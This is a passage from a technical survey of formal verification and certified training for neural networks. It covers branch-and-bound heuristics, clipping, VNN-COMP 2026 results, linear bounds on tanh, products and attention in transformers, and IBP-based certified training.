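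Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extended this trial from one level of splits to two. Since trials are slow, they used them only near the top of the tree and then returned to a faster rule. They also favoured splits that help both sides. If a split fixes a further neurons in one case and b in the other, one of their scores is

ab/(a + b + 1)

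This gives 2.3 for five and five but only 0.8 for nine and one.

The gain depended heavily on the verifier. In Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors, lookahead raised the number of solved instances on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235. Other settings solved between 36 and 47. With the same base rule, the change on four sets of digit classifiers ranged from one fewer solved instance to nine more, out of 500. In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, lookahead raised the number solved only from 617 to 619 out of 1,072. On the properties that this verifier proved by splitting, however, the average speedup was between 15% and 24%, depending on the benchmark.

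Lookahead wastes time on easy problems. It increased the solving time of one easy Marabou instance from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, almost all of it taken up by trial splits, although it cut the time for a hard instance from 538 to 66 seconds.

### Using the failed proof as a guide

A failed bound gives the verifier the input where the linear bound is lowest. If the real margin there is positive, some relaxation must be loose at that input, and the verifier can look for the neuron responsible. Li, Song and Li (2026) built the branching rule DRG-BaB on this idea in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*. It scores each neuron by multiplying the size of its coefficient in the linear bound by the height of the upper line above the true ReLU at that input.

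For the small classifier, the bound before any split is 0.5 − x1. It is lowest along the whole right edge, and the rule for ties picks the point (1, −1). At that point, the pre-activation of a1 is 0, where its line is too high by 1, and the pre-activation of a2 is 2, where its line is exact. Both coefficients are −1, so a1 scores 1 and a2 scores 0. The verifier therefore splits first on x1 + x2, the pre-activation of a1.

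The width of a neuron's range can be a misleading guide to which neuron to split. In an example from Li and colleagues, one neuron ranges from −2 to 18 and another from −4 to 4. At the failing input, their pre-activations are 8 and 0. The upper line is too high by 1 for the first neuron and by 2 for the second, so the second is the better one to split even though its range is narrower.

The rule ignores errors from lower lines because α-CROWN can reduce them by changing the lines' slopes. On one CIFAR-10 network, counting both kinds of error raised the average number of branches from 9 to 976 on the instances that both versions solved.

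Compared with BaBSR and FSB, the results were mixed:

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

These are average numbers of branches, with average times in brackets. A few hard instances dominate the averages, since the median is at most 52 branches for every method and network. On the wide network, DRG-BaB needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of instances but had a higher average. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and was slower than DRG-BaB only on the deep one.

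### Clipping away what is already proved

The linear bound from a failed case often proves part of that case. For the unsplit small classifier, 0.5 − x1 is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5, so only inputs with x1 ≥ 0.5 still need checking. On that smaller box, both pre-activations lie between −0.5 and 2, and the new bound is

1.7 − 1.6x1

Its minimum is 0.1, which proves the margin without any split.

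Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. For each linear constraint, a short formula gives the smallest box that contains the inputs not yet proven safe. Their verifier splits a box, then clips both halves with the bound inherited from the parent. For the small classifier, splitting at x1 = 0 and then clipping would leave nothing to check in the left half and shrink the right half to the box above.

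The second method, complete clipping, tightens the intermediate bounds of individual neurons. Suppose a·x + c is a linear lower bound on a neuron's pre-activation, and every input in the case satisfies g·x + h ≤ 0. As in β-CROWN, the verifier adds β(g·x + h) to the bound and looks for the β ≥ 0 that makes its minimum over the input box as large as possible. This minimum is a concave, piecewise linear function of β, with breakpoints where a coefficient aⱼ + βgⱼ reaches 0. The verifier can find the exact maximum by sorting these breakpoints, without taking gradient steps. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics card, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

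The constraints can also come from neuron splits. If a case requires z ≥ 0, any linear upper bound on z must also be at least 0 for every input in that case, which is a linear constraint on the inputs.

The next table shows the effect of complete clipping on three benchmarks with input splitting. The times are totals for the instances that the verifier proved.

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases with clipping | Time without | Time with |
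|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stability (lsnc) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| Aircraft networks (ACAS Xu) | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the cases on the first benchmark but reduced the running time by only 27%, and on the third benchmark it almost doubled the running time. It does more work on each case, so having fewer cases does not guarantee a faster proof. Relaxed clipping was the fastest version on the second and third benchmarks.

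Clipping made more difference on a very hard problem, verifying a stability property of a simulated quadrotor over a large range of states. α,β-CROWN reached its three-day time limit without clipping and with relaxed clipping alone, but finished in 29 hours with complete clipping.

To verify image classifiers by splitting on neurons, Zhou and colleagues combined clipping with BICCOS's cutting planes. The number of verified images rose from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100, where at most 168 could be safe, and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet, where at most 157 could be.

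### Skipping levels of the tree

Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound after every split, even when the case needs ten more splits. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid the intermediate computations. Along each path down the tree, the bound usually changes from negative to positive at one depth, which they call the verdict boundary. Their method, BMiner, splits on several neurons at once to find that depth sooner.

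The better of its two versions extrapolates the bound linearly. If the bound is −2 at the root and −0.8 after three splits, it predicts a bound of 0 after five and tests that case next. If the prediction is wrong, it corrects the estimate and finishes with a binary search. The verifier must still check the other side of each skipped split, so it adds those cases to the list to keep the proof complete.

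Bounds can fall after a split when the multipliers are badly chosen, as the class 2 example showed. A fall does not make the method unsound, but it can make the search less efficient. For four of the five networks, 97% to 99% of the paths in α,β-CROWN's trees had no falls, compared with 72% for the fifth. The extrapolating version cut α,β-CROWN's average verification time by 17% to 29% across the networks, though in the worst case it took 17% longer. The other version, which doubles the number of splits it skips, saved only about 4% on four of the networks.

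The order in which a verifier checks the cases also affects its speed, mainly on unsafe inputs. This is because it can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, but has to check every case to prove an input safe. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) introduces Oliva, a tool that starts with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. It estimates this likelihood from how negative the bound is and how many neurons are already fixed in the case. Oliva was up to 80 times faster than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 problems, with the largest gains on unsafe ones.

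### How many problems verifiers now decide

In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN gave correct verdicts on 3,164 of 3,373 instances, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. That left 209 instances (6%) without a correct verdict. Vibecheck came second and proved 1,947 properties, while NeuralSAT proved 1,639 and PyRAT 1,586.

These totals don't compare the tools fairly, because α,β-CROWN entered 24 benchmarks and CORA only 13. In 2025, CORA entered nine of 25 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 totals also depend heavily on one benchmark, which supplies almost a third of the instances and whose sentence classifiers have just 128 hidden neurons.

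Results on individual benchmarks are more informative. This table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven of them:

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins (aircraft maintenance) | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Cersyve (control safety) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
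| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

When Reluplex was first run on the aircraft networks, it took days to decide some properties and never finished others. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per property.

They also show how much splitting contributes. The organisers' comparison included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN, then stops without splitting. It proved 54 of the aircraft properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. So SuperSimple's bounds could not prove at least 85 true properties, 61% of those α,β-CROWN proved.

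The undecided instances are concentrated in image classifiers, partly because of how the benchmarks were built. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN can verify. For the last benchmark in the table, the designers chose 18 of the 60 instances because α,β-CROWN had failed to decide them in 1,000 seconds. The shares in the table therefore do not estimate how often a verifier would fail on ordinary images.

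### What a timeout leaves open

Suppose a verifier with input splitting runs out of time on the small classifier just after the first cut. It has proved the left half of the square, and the right half has a bound of −1/6. In the unsafe version, which adds 0.8 to the score y1, every bound falls by 0.8. The left half is still proved, with a bound of about 0.37, and the right half's bound is still negative. Both runs have proved half of the region, though only the first input is safe.

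A verifier that has closed 99% of its cases also cannot certify the input as safe, because a single counterexample in the last 1% would make the input unsafe. The unfinished run still improves the overall bound, which has risen from −0.5 to −1/6 for the safe classifier.

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, α,β-CROWN timed out on both safe and unsafe inputs. They gave it 1,000 seconds for each of 500 problems, and it left 129 undecided. Oliva found counterexamples to 44 of the 500 problems, while α,β-CROWN found them for only 7, so at least 37 of the undecided problems were unsafe. The extrapolating version of BMiner proved nine more problems safe than α,β-CROWN did, so at least nine of the undecided problems were safe. The status of up to 83 others remains unknown.

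## Smooth activations, products and attention

Most of the networks discussed so far, including the small classifier, use only ReLUs, which are linear on each side of zero. Other networks use smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, also multiply and divide values that depend on the input. Backward substitution can handle all these operations if the verifier bounds each one above and below by linear functions. But the operations are curved, so splitting a range reduces the error of these bounds without removing it.

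### Tangents and chords

Tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape, curving upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. A chord, the straight line between two points on the graph, therefore lies above the curve on the negative side and below it on the positive side. For tangents it is the other way round. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, bound tanh between l and u as follows:

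| Range | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | Chord | Tangent at the midpoint |
| u ≤ 0 | Tangent at the midpoint | Chord |
| l < 0 < u | Tangent that passes through the right end | Tangent that passes through the left end |

A binary search finds the touching points in the last row. The same rules work for the sigmoid, which equals (1 + tanh(z/2))/2.

For tanh on inputs from 0 to 2, the lower bound is the chord 0.48z, which is too low by up to 0.28, and the upper bound is the tangent 0.34 + 0.42z, which is too high by up to 0.34. On inputs from −2 to 2, the upper bound is 0.20 + 0.58z, which is too high by 0.40 at z = 2.

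A ReLU adds no error once its input range lies on one side of zero, but tanh always adds some. For an input range of width w on one side of zero, the upper and lower linear bounds on tanh are each off by at most about 0.1w², so halving the width cuts this limit to a quarter.

Verifiers can tune these lines too. For a ReLU, α-CROWN varies the slope of the lower line. For a smooth function, it moves the point where the tangent touches the curve. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended this tuning to sine and GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Checking a pair of lines takes less work than finding it. Zhong and colleagues' zero-knowledge system therefore searches for the lines outside the cryptographic proof, so the proof only has to establish four inequalities at single points.

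### Products of two variables

Suppose x lies between lx and ux, and y between ly and uy. Then x − lx and y − ly are both non-negative, so

(x − lx)(y − ly) ≥ 0

Multiplying this out gives xy ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly, a linear lower bound on the product. The other three corners of the box give a second lower bound and two upper bounds. Together, these are the McCormick planes. When x and y both lie between −1 and 1, they are

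xy ≥ −x − y − 1

xy ≥ x + y − 1

xy ≤ x − y + 1

xy ≤ −x + y + 1

At the centre of the square, the product is 0, both lower planes equal −1, and both upper planes equal 1. If the verifier keeps all four planes, this error of 1 is the largest anywhere. For a box with sides wx and wy, the largest error is wx·wy/4.

Backward substitution keeps only one plane on each side, which can be much looser than keeping both. At (1, 1), the first lower plane is −3 while the product is 1, a gap of 4. In 2020, Shi and colleagues proved that no single plane leaves less volume between itself and the product than a McCormick plane. The two lower planes leave the same volume, so the method always used the first.

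Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a lower bound, as Li and colleagues point out, so a verifier can tune the weights by gradient ascent. The 2024 paper by Shi and colleagues added this to α,β-CROWN. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrive at the same family of planes by another route. They write the larger of two planes P1 and P2 as

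P1 + ReLU(P2 − P1)

and replace the ReLU with the usual lower line of slope α. A slope of 0 gives P1, a slope of 1 gives P2, and the slopes in between give the weighted averages.

No choice of weights can restore a lost relationship between x and y. For example, if y equals x, the product is x², which is never negative, but the first plane becomes −2x − 1, which has a minimum of −3. Averaging the two planes equally raises the lower bound to −1. No other weighting does better, because every weighted average equals −1 at the centre.

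### Where an attention layer loses precision

A transformer represents a sentence or an image as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or image patch. In an attention layer, linear maps turn each vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer then computes

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ)/(exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + …)

outputᵢ = pᵢ₁v₁ + pᵢ₂v₂ + …

where d is the number of entries in a query. The second step, softmax, turns the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is therefore a weighted average of the values.

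Take a very small case with one input x between −1 and 1, the query x, the keys x and −x, and two values that are both 1. The scores are x² and −x², and the output is p1 + p2, which is always 1. If the margin is the output minus 0.5, it is always 0.5. This table shows what happens when a verifier keeps only a range for each quantity:

| Quantity | True range | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| Score s1 = x² | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
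| Score s2 = −x² | −1 to 0 | −1 to 1 |
| exp(s1) | 1 to 2.72 | 0.37 to 2.72 |
| p1, as a quotient | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0.07 to 3.69 |
| p1, rewritten as below | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| p1 + p2 | 1 | 0.24 to 1.76 |

The bounds first loosen in the product of queries and keys, because the planes treat the two as independent although both come from x. These errors add up in larger layers. If queries and keys have 64 entries, each with a range of width 0.2, each product can be off by 0.01. The score, which is the sum of the 64 products divided by √64 = 8, can then be off by 64 × 0.01/8 = 0.08. With ranges ten times as wide, it can be off by 8.

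The exponential is convex, so the verifier bounds it above with a chord and below with a tangent. The tangent must stay positive because the next step divides by a sum of exponentials. For a score between −1 and 1, the tangent at the midpoint is 1 + s, which reaches 0 at the left end. The rule of Shi and colleagues therefore moves the touching point slightly left, to −0.01. At the left end, the new tangent is still only about 0.01, while the exponential is 0.37. If the verifier used these lines to find the range of a denominator with two exponentials, its upper bound on the reciprocal would be about 50, although the true maximum is 1.36. Also keeping the interval bound on each exponential avoids this problem.

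The division loses precision because exp(s1) is in both the numerator and the denominator. Treating the two as independent gives p1 an upper limit of 3.69, although a softmax weight can never exceed 1. Dividing both by exp(s1) gives

p1 = 1/(1 + exp(s2 − s1))

which removes the repetition and lowers the limit to 0.88.

Even the rewritten formula bounds each weight separately. Either weight can be 0.12 for some scores in the computed ranges, but the other is then 0.88. The separate bounds allow both weights to be 0.12 at once, which gives a lower bound of 0.24 for the output and −0.26 for the margin, so the verifier returns "unknown".

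Linear bounds preserve most of this relationship. The lower lines for the two weights are

p1 ≥ 0.473 + 0.204(s1 − s2)

p2 ≥ 0.473 + 0.204(s2 − s1)

The scores cancel in the sum, which leaves a lower bound of about 0.945 on the output and proves the margin positive. The bound is 0.055 below the true output of 1 because each line has to stay below its own curve, and nothing makes the two lines add up to 1. This gap grows with the values. If both were 100, the output would be exactly 100, but its lower bound would be about 94.5.

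In a real layer the values also depend on the input, so bounding their products with the attention weights requires another set of planes. For a weight between 0.12 and 0.88 and a value between −1 and 1, the four planes can be off by 0.38.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers usually normalise each vector before or after an attention layer by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared difference from the mean. If an entry's difference from the mean could be positive or negative, the best constant lower bound on the square of that difference is 0. When this happens for many entries, the verifier's lower bound on the standard deviation is close to 0, so its bounds on the normalised entries become very large. The actual normalised entries of a vector with n entries cannot exceed √(n − 1), or about 16 for 256 entries.

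Shi and colleagues measured the effect of normalisation on verifying a one-layer transformer that classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The verifier allowed one word's embedding, the vector that represents the word, to move within a Euclidean ball. With standard normalisation, the average certified radius was 0.13% of the distance to the nearest word that changed the decision. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation raised this to 48%, while accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.5%. They used this simpler normalisation in their main experiments.

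### Early transformer verifiers

Shi and colleagues published the first method for verifying transformers in 2020. Full backward substitution is slow on transformers because every output position depends on every input position, so they carried linear bounds forwards through the attention layers and used backward substitution for the rest. On small Yelp models, the combined method took 26 seconds and certified an average ℓ2 radius of 0.946. Full backward substitution took 140 seconds and certified 0.947, while a fully forward method took 12 seconds and certified 0.599.

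The next table shows average ℓ2 radii for the larger Yelp models, computed from ten sentences:

| Layers | IBP | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

IBP's certified radius shrinks about a thousandfold with each extra layer. Linear bounds do far better, but their certified radius still falls from 48% to 7% of the distance in the last column. These percentages may overstate the looseness, because the ball also contains vectors that don't correspond to any word, and one of those could change the decision at a shorter distance.

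Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, another verifier for transformers, in 2021. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the linear bounds on softmax with tighter curved ones for use in convex optimisation. It derived one set from exponentials and reciprocals, and another from the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

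### Splitting curved functions with GenBaB

GenBaB, the method in the 2024 paper by Shi and colleagues, extends branch and bound to smooth functions and products by splitting the range of an input to one of these operations. For a ReLU, splitting at 0 removes the error, and no other split point is useful. For tanh between −2 and 2, splitting at 0 reduces the area between the two bounding lines only from 1.59 to 1.12. For xy on the square from −1 to 1, halving the range of x halves the largest error of the four planes, from 1 to 0.5. No finite number of splits makes these functions linear, so the earlier argument that branch and bound is complete does not apply.

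GenBaB chooses each split point from a table it computes once per network. For many possible ranges, the table lists the point that minimizes the total gap between the upper and lower bounds. Building the table took 49 seconds for sigmoid networks and about 12 minutes for transformers. To choose which value to split, GenBaB estimates the new margin bound by reusing linear bounds stored from the first run, without another full backward pass.

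The experiments used CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, after removing images that plain CROWN could verify and images for which PGD found a counterexample. On networks with four layers of 100 neurons, splitting raised the number of images verified, out of 100, from 28 to 58 for sigmoid, 25 to 49 for tanh, 44 to 82 for GeLU and 4 to 60 for sine. Choosing which value to split mattered more than choosing where to split it. For the sine network with midpoint splits, an older selection rule verified 9 images and the new rule verified 56. Optimising the split points raised this to 60. Splitting helped much less with larger perturbations, raising the count for the GeLU network only from 34 to 35 at ε = 8/255.

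For vision transformers, the gain came almost entirely from splitting ReLUs, which these networks use between attention layers:

| Network | Images left after filtering | DeepT | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

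Across the four networks, splitting only ReLUs raised the number of verified images from 22 to 235 out of 300. Splitting products and softmax operations as well verified only seven more, for a total of 242.

Shi and colleagues also compared GenBaB with Wei and colleagues' curved softmax bounds on 500 MNIST images at ε = 0.02, using single-layer attention networks of three sizes. The curved bounds verified 406, 358 and 206 images, and GenBaB verified 450, 455 and 232. On the largest network, α,β-CROWN without splitting verified 176, fewer than the curved bounds. PGD found no adversarial example for 482 images on that network, so GenBaB left more than half of those undecided.

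### Larger transformers and vision models

The transformers in the competition benchmarks are still small. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the two in the 2025 vision transformer benchmark have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. They reach about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the benchmark uses a perturbation of ε = 1/255. The designers kept the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. They also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which in a trained network is a fixed linear map plus a constant.

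Much larger networks appear in benchmarks where only a few inputs vary. The image generation benchmark, which includes vision transformers, has networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN left only one of its cases undecided, compared with a fifth of the CIFAR-100 cases. The CIFAR-100 classifiers in the 2025 competition are smaller, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, but have 3,072 inputs. The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

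For text, Liu and colleagues tested transformers with up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. They perturbed one word's embedding in each of 1,400 verification tasks and measured the largest radius they could certify. With tuned planes, this radius was up to 3.6 times that of the 2020 method on six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times on TinyBERT. The two methods were about equal on one-layer models because these have fewer products to tighten.

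Even TinyBERT is much smaller than the language models that companies deploy. In 2020, Shi and colleagues left out BERT, the model TinyBERT is based on, because existing methods could not verify it tightly. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still described transformer verification as being at a very early stage. Their models classify sentences using only an encoder and have no decoder, the part of a transformer that generates text.

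## Training networks whose bounds are tight

Certified training changes the network itself, unlike the methods so far, which look for a tighter bound on a network that is already trained. It computes bounds during training and adjusts the weights to raise them, so that even a loose method can later prove most safe inputs safe. The drawback is that the network usually gets more unaltered inputs wrong.

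### The loss on worst-case margins

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which for an input with margins m₁, m₂ and so on equals

ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …)

The loss is close to 0 when every margin is large and positive, and it falls whenever a margin rises. Putting lower bounds on the margins into this formula therefore gives a number at least as large as the loss at any input in the region. Gowal and colleagues train on a mixture, with κ between 0 and 1:

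κ × (loss at the original input) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the IBP bounds)

The small classifier has margins of 2.5 and 0.5 at the centre, which give a loss of 0.52. IBP's bounds of −1.5 and −0.5 give a loss of 1.96. The largest loss at any input in the square is 0.60, so most of the 1.96 comes from loose bounds. Training can lower the loss on the bounds by tightening the intervals, even if the network's true worst case stays the same.

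To see how, give x2 a weight w in the first two neurons:

a1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2)

a2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2)

The original network has w = 1. For any w from 0 to 1, a1 + a2 is at most 2, so the true minimum margin against class 1 is 0.5. IBP's bound on this margin is 0.5 − 2w, which rises from −1.5 to 0.5 as w shrinks to 0. The loss at the centre does not depend on w, so training reduces w only because of the loss on the bounds. The bound against class 2 stays at −0.5, but halving the weight of a3 in the score y2 raises it to 0.5. With that change and w = 0.2, IBP's bounds are 0.1 and 0.5, so it proves the input safe.

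This change can make the network less accurate. At w = 0 the network doesn't use x2, so it gives the same output for inputs that differ only in x2.

### Raising ε and the weight of the bound gradually

Gowal and colleagues start with ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is ordinary training, then slowly raise ε to its target and lower κ, usually to 1/2. Interval bounds on a network with random weights can be extremely wide, and training with the target ε from the start is unstable. In their experiments, raising ε gradually was necessary, and lowering κ gradually gave higher accuracy on unaltered images. They sometimes trained with a larger ε than they tested with, which helped the networks generalise.

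The original schedule took hundreds of passes through the training data. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) shortened it by using initial weights that keep the intervals from growing. The method draws the weights of a layer with n inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, so the layer doubles the interval radius and the ReLU roughly halves it. The method also adds batch normalisation, which improves the balance between active and inactive neurons.

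Later work often dropped the gradual change in κ. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, restored it and used an automatic search to tune it along with the other settings. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, their network trained with CROWN-IBP bounds reached 76.78% standard accuracy (the share of unaltered images classified correctly) and 59.86% verified accuracy, compared with 71.52% and 53.97% in the original CROWN-IBP results.

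### Stable neurons and matching signs

After IBP training, interval bounds are often nearly as good as exact ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues verified 31.56% of test images with IBP alone and 32.04% with a MILP solver. At 2/255 the difference was larger, 44.12% compared with 50.02%.

One reason these networks have tighter bounds is that fewer of their neurons are unstable. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) estimated the number of unstable neurons by running 50 perturbed copies of each image through the network and counting the neurons that switched between active and inactive. This can miss some unstable neurons, but on certified networks the count was close to the upper limit from IBP. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training.

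Many of the stable neurons are inactive, but this unused capacity doesn't necessarily make the network less accurate. Two newer methods left even more neurons inactive than IBP did on this task and had higher standard and verified accuracy.

The weights also change in a way that limits cancellation between layers. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this with propagation tightness. For a network of two linear layers it is

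τ = (radius from |W₂W₁|) / (radius from |W₂||W₁|)

τ is the true output radius divided by IBP's, so it is 1 when the intervals are exact and close to 0 when they are very loose. In the earlier example of 20 rotating layers, τ is 1/1,024. In a ReLU network, τ depends on the input because it is computed using only the neurons active at that input. At inputs where both a1 and a2 are active in the small classifier, τ for the margin against class 1 is 1/(1 + w), which rises from 1/2 to 1 as w falls from 1 to 0.

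For two linear layers, the intervals are exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. In the small classifier, both paths from x1 to the margin are negative. The paths from x2 have weights −w and w, which cancel in the real network, but IBP adds their magnitudes. The sign condition is very restrictive because, if no weight is zero, a designer can freely choose only 19 of the 100 signs in a combined 10 by 10 matrix.

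### Width and depth

Random weights rarely satisfy the sign condition. With n hidden neurons, each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of n terms with random signs, so its magnitude typically grows in proportion to √n. IBP adds up the absolute values of these terms, giving a total that grows in proportion to n. At the start of training, τ is therefore about √(π/(2n)), or 0.056 for 500 neurons. τ also falls exponentially with depth. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change τ, because both radii change by the same factor.

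IBP training raises τ, in one set of experiments to as much as 0.98. Training on PGD examples barely changes it.

Mao and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks of different depths and widths with IBP. Verified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, although deeper networks can represent more functions. Making a seven-layer network up to 16 times wider kept raising this accuracy, but by smaller and smaller amounts. This fits the theory, since extra width loosens intervals much more slowly than extra depth. Gains on test images were modest. Doubling the width raised one method's verified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.84% to 63.28% but lowered plain IBP's at 8/255 from 34.17% to 33.98%.

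### Mixing bounds with attacks

Newer training methods rely less on interval bounds. SABR, for example, runs an attack and then applies IBP only to a small box around the point the attack finds. If the attack on the original small classifier ends at (1, 1), a box a fifth as wide as the input region covers values from 0.6 to 1 for both inputs. IBP's bound against class 1 is 0.1 on this box, compared with −1.5 on the whole square.

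MTL-IBP instead takes a weighted average of two losses, with weight α on the loss on the IBP bounds and 1 − α on the loss at the attacked point. For the small classifier these losses are 1.96 and 0.60, so α = 0.1 gives a combined loss of 0.74.

Both training losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, but the final verdicts are still sound because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

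The next table compares methods on a small CIFAR-10 network, with accuracies in percent. IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak penalty based on interval bounds, and its accuracies come from earlier work.

| Method | τ at 2/255 | Standard | Verified | τ at 8/255 | Standard | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
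| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At both radii, standard accuracy falls as τ rises. At 2/255, the extra tightness also lowers verified accuracy, because a strong verifier can work with looser intervals. At 8/255, the two methods with the tightest intervals verify the most images.

### The paradox of certified training

A tighter relaxation estimates the worst case better, so it should also be better for training. Often the opposite happens. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained networks with five relaxations, using the same one for training and verification. They scored each relaxation's tightness by how many images it verified on a normally trained network, over a range of radii. In this table, the last two columns give verified accuracy after certified training,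 in per cent:

| Relaxation | Tightness score | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2 | Out of memory |

The second relaxation, hBox, treats linear layers exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs. It is always at least as tight as IBP, so it would verify at least 86.8% of the MNIST images on the IBP-trained network. Training with hBox reached only 83.7%, so better weights existed that gradient descent did not find.

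### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss, discontinuity and sensitivity.

For example, CROWN's lower bound on the output 1 + ReLU(x + w), with x between −1 and 1, is discontinuous at w = 0. The true minimum is 1 for any w from −1 to 1. When w is at most 0, CROWN uses slope 0 for the lower line, which gives the exact bound. When w is positive, the area rule switches to slope 1 and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1, and following its gradient to raise the bound increases w, although lowering w to 0 would raise the bound to 1. The earlier network with two hidden layers is exactly at such a jump, since its bound is 0.5 with slope 0 and 0 with slope 1.

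Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound becomes as the weights change. If training shifts the first layer's weights by an amount δ in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on δ. Later layers combine many such fractions, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials in δ. For four hidden layers of 100 neurons, the worst-case limit on their degree is 5.4 billion. A loss computed from such a bound can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

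IBP has neither problem. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) proved that IBP training finds a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough.

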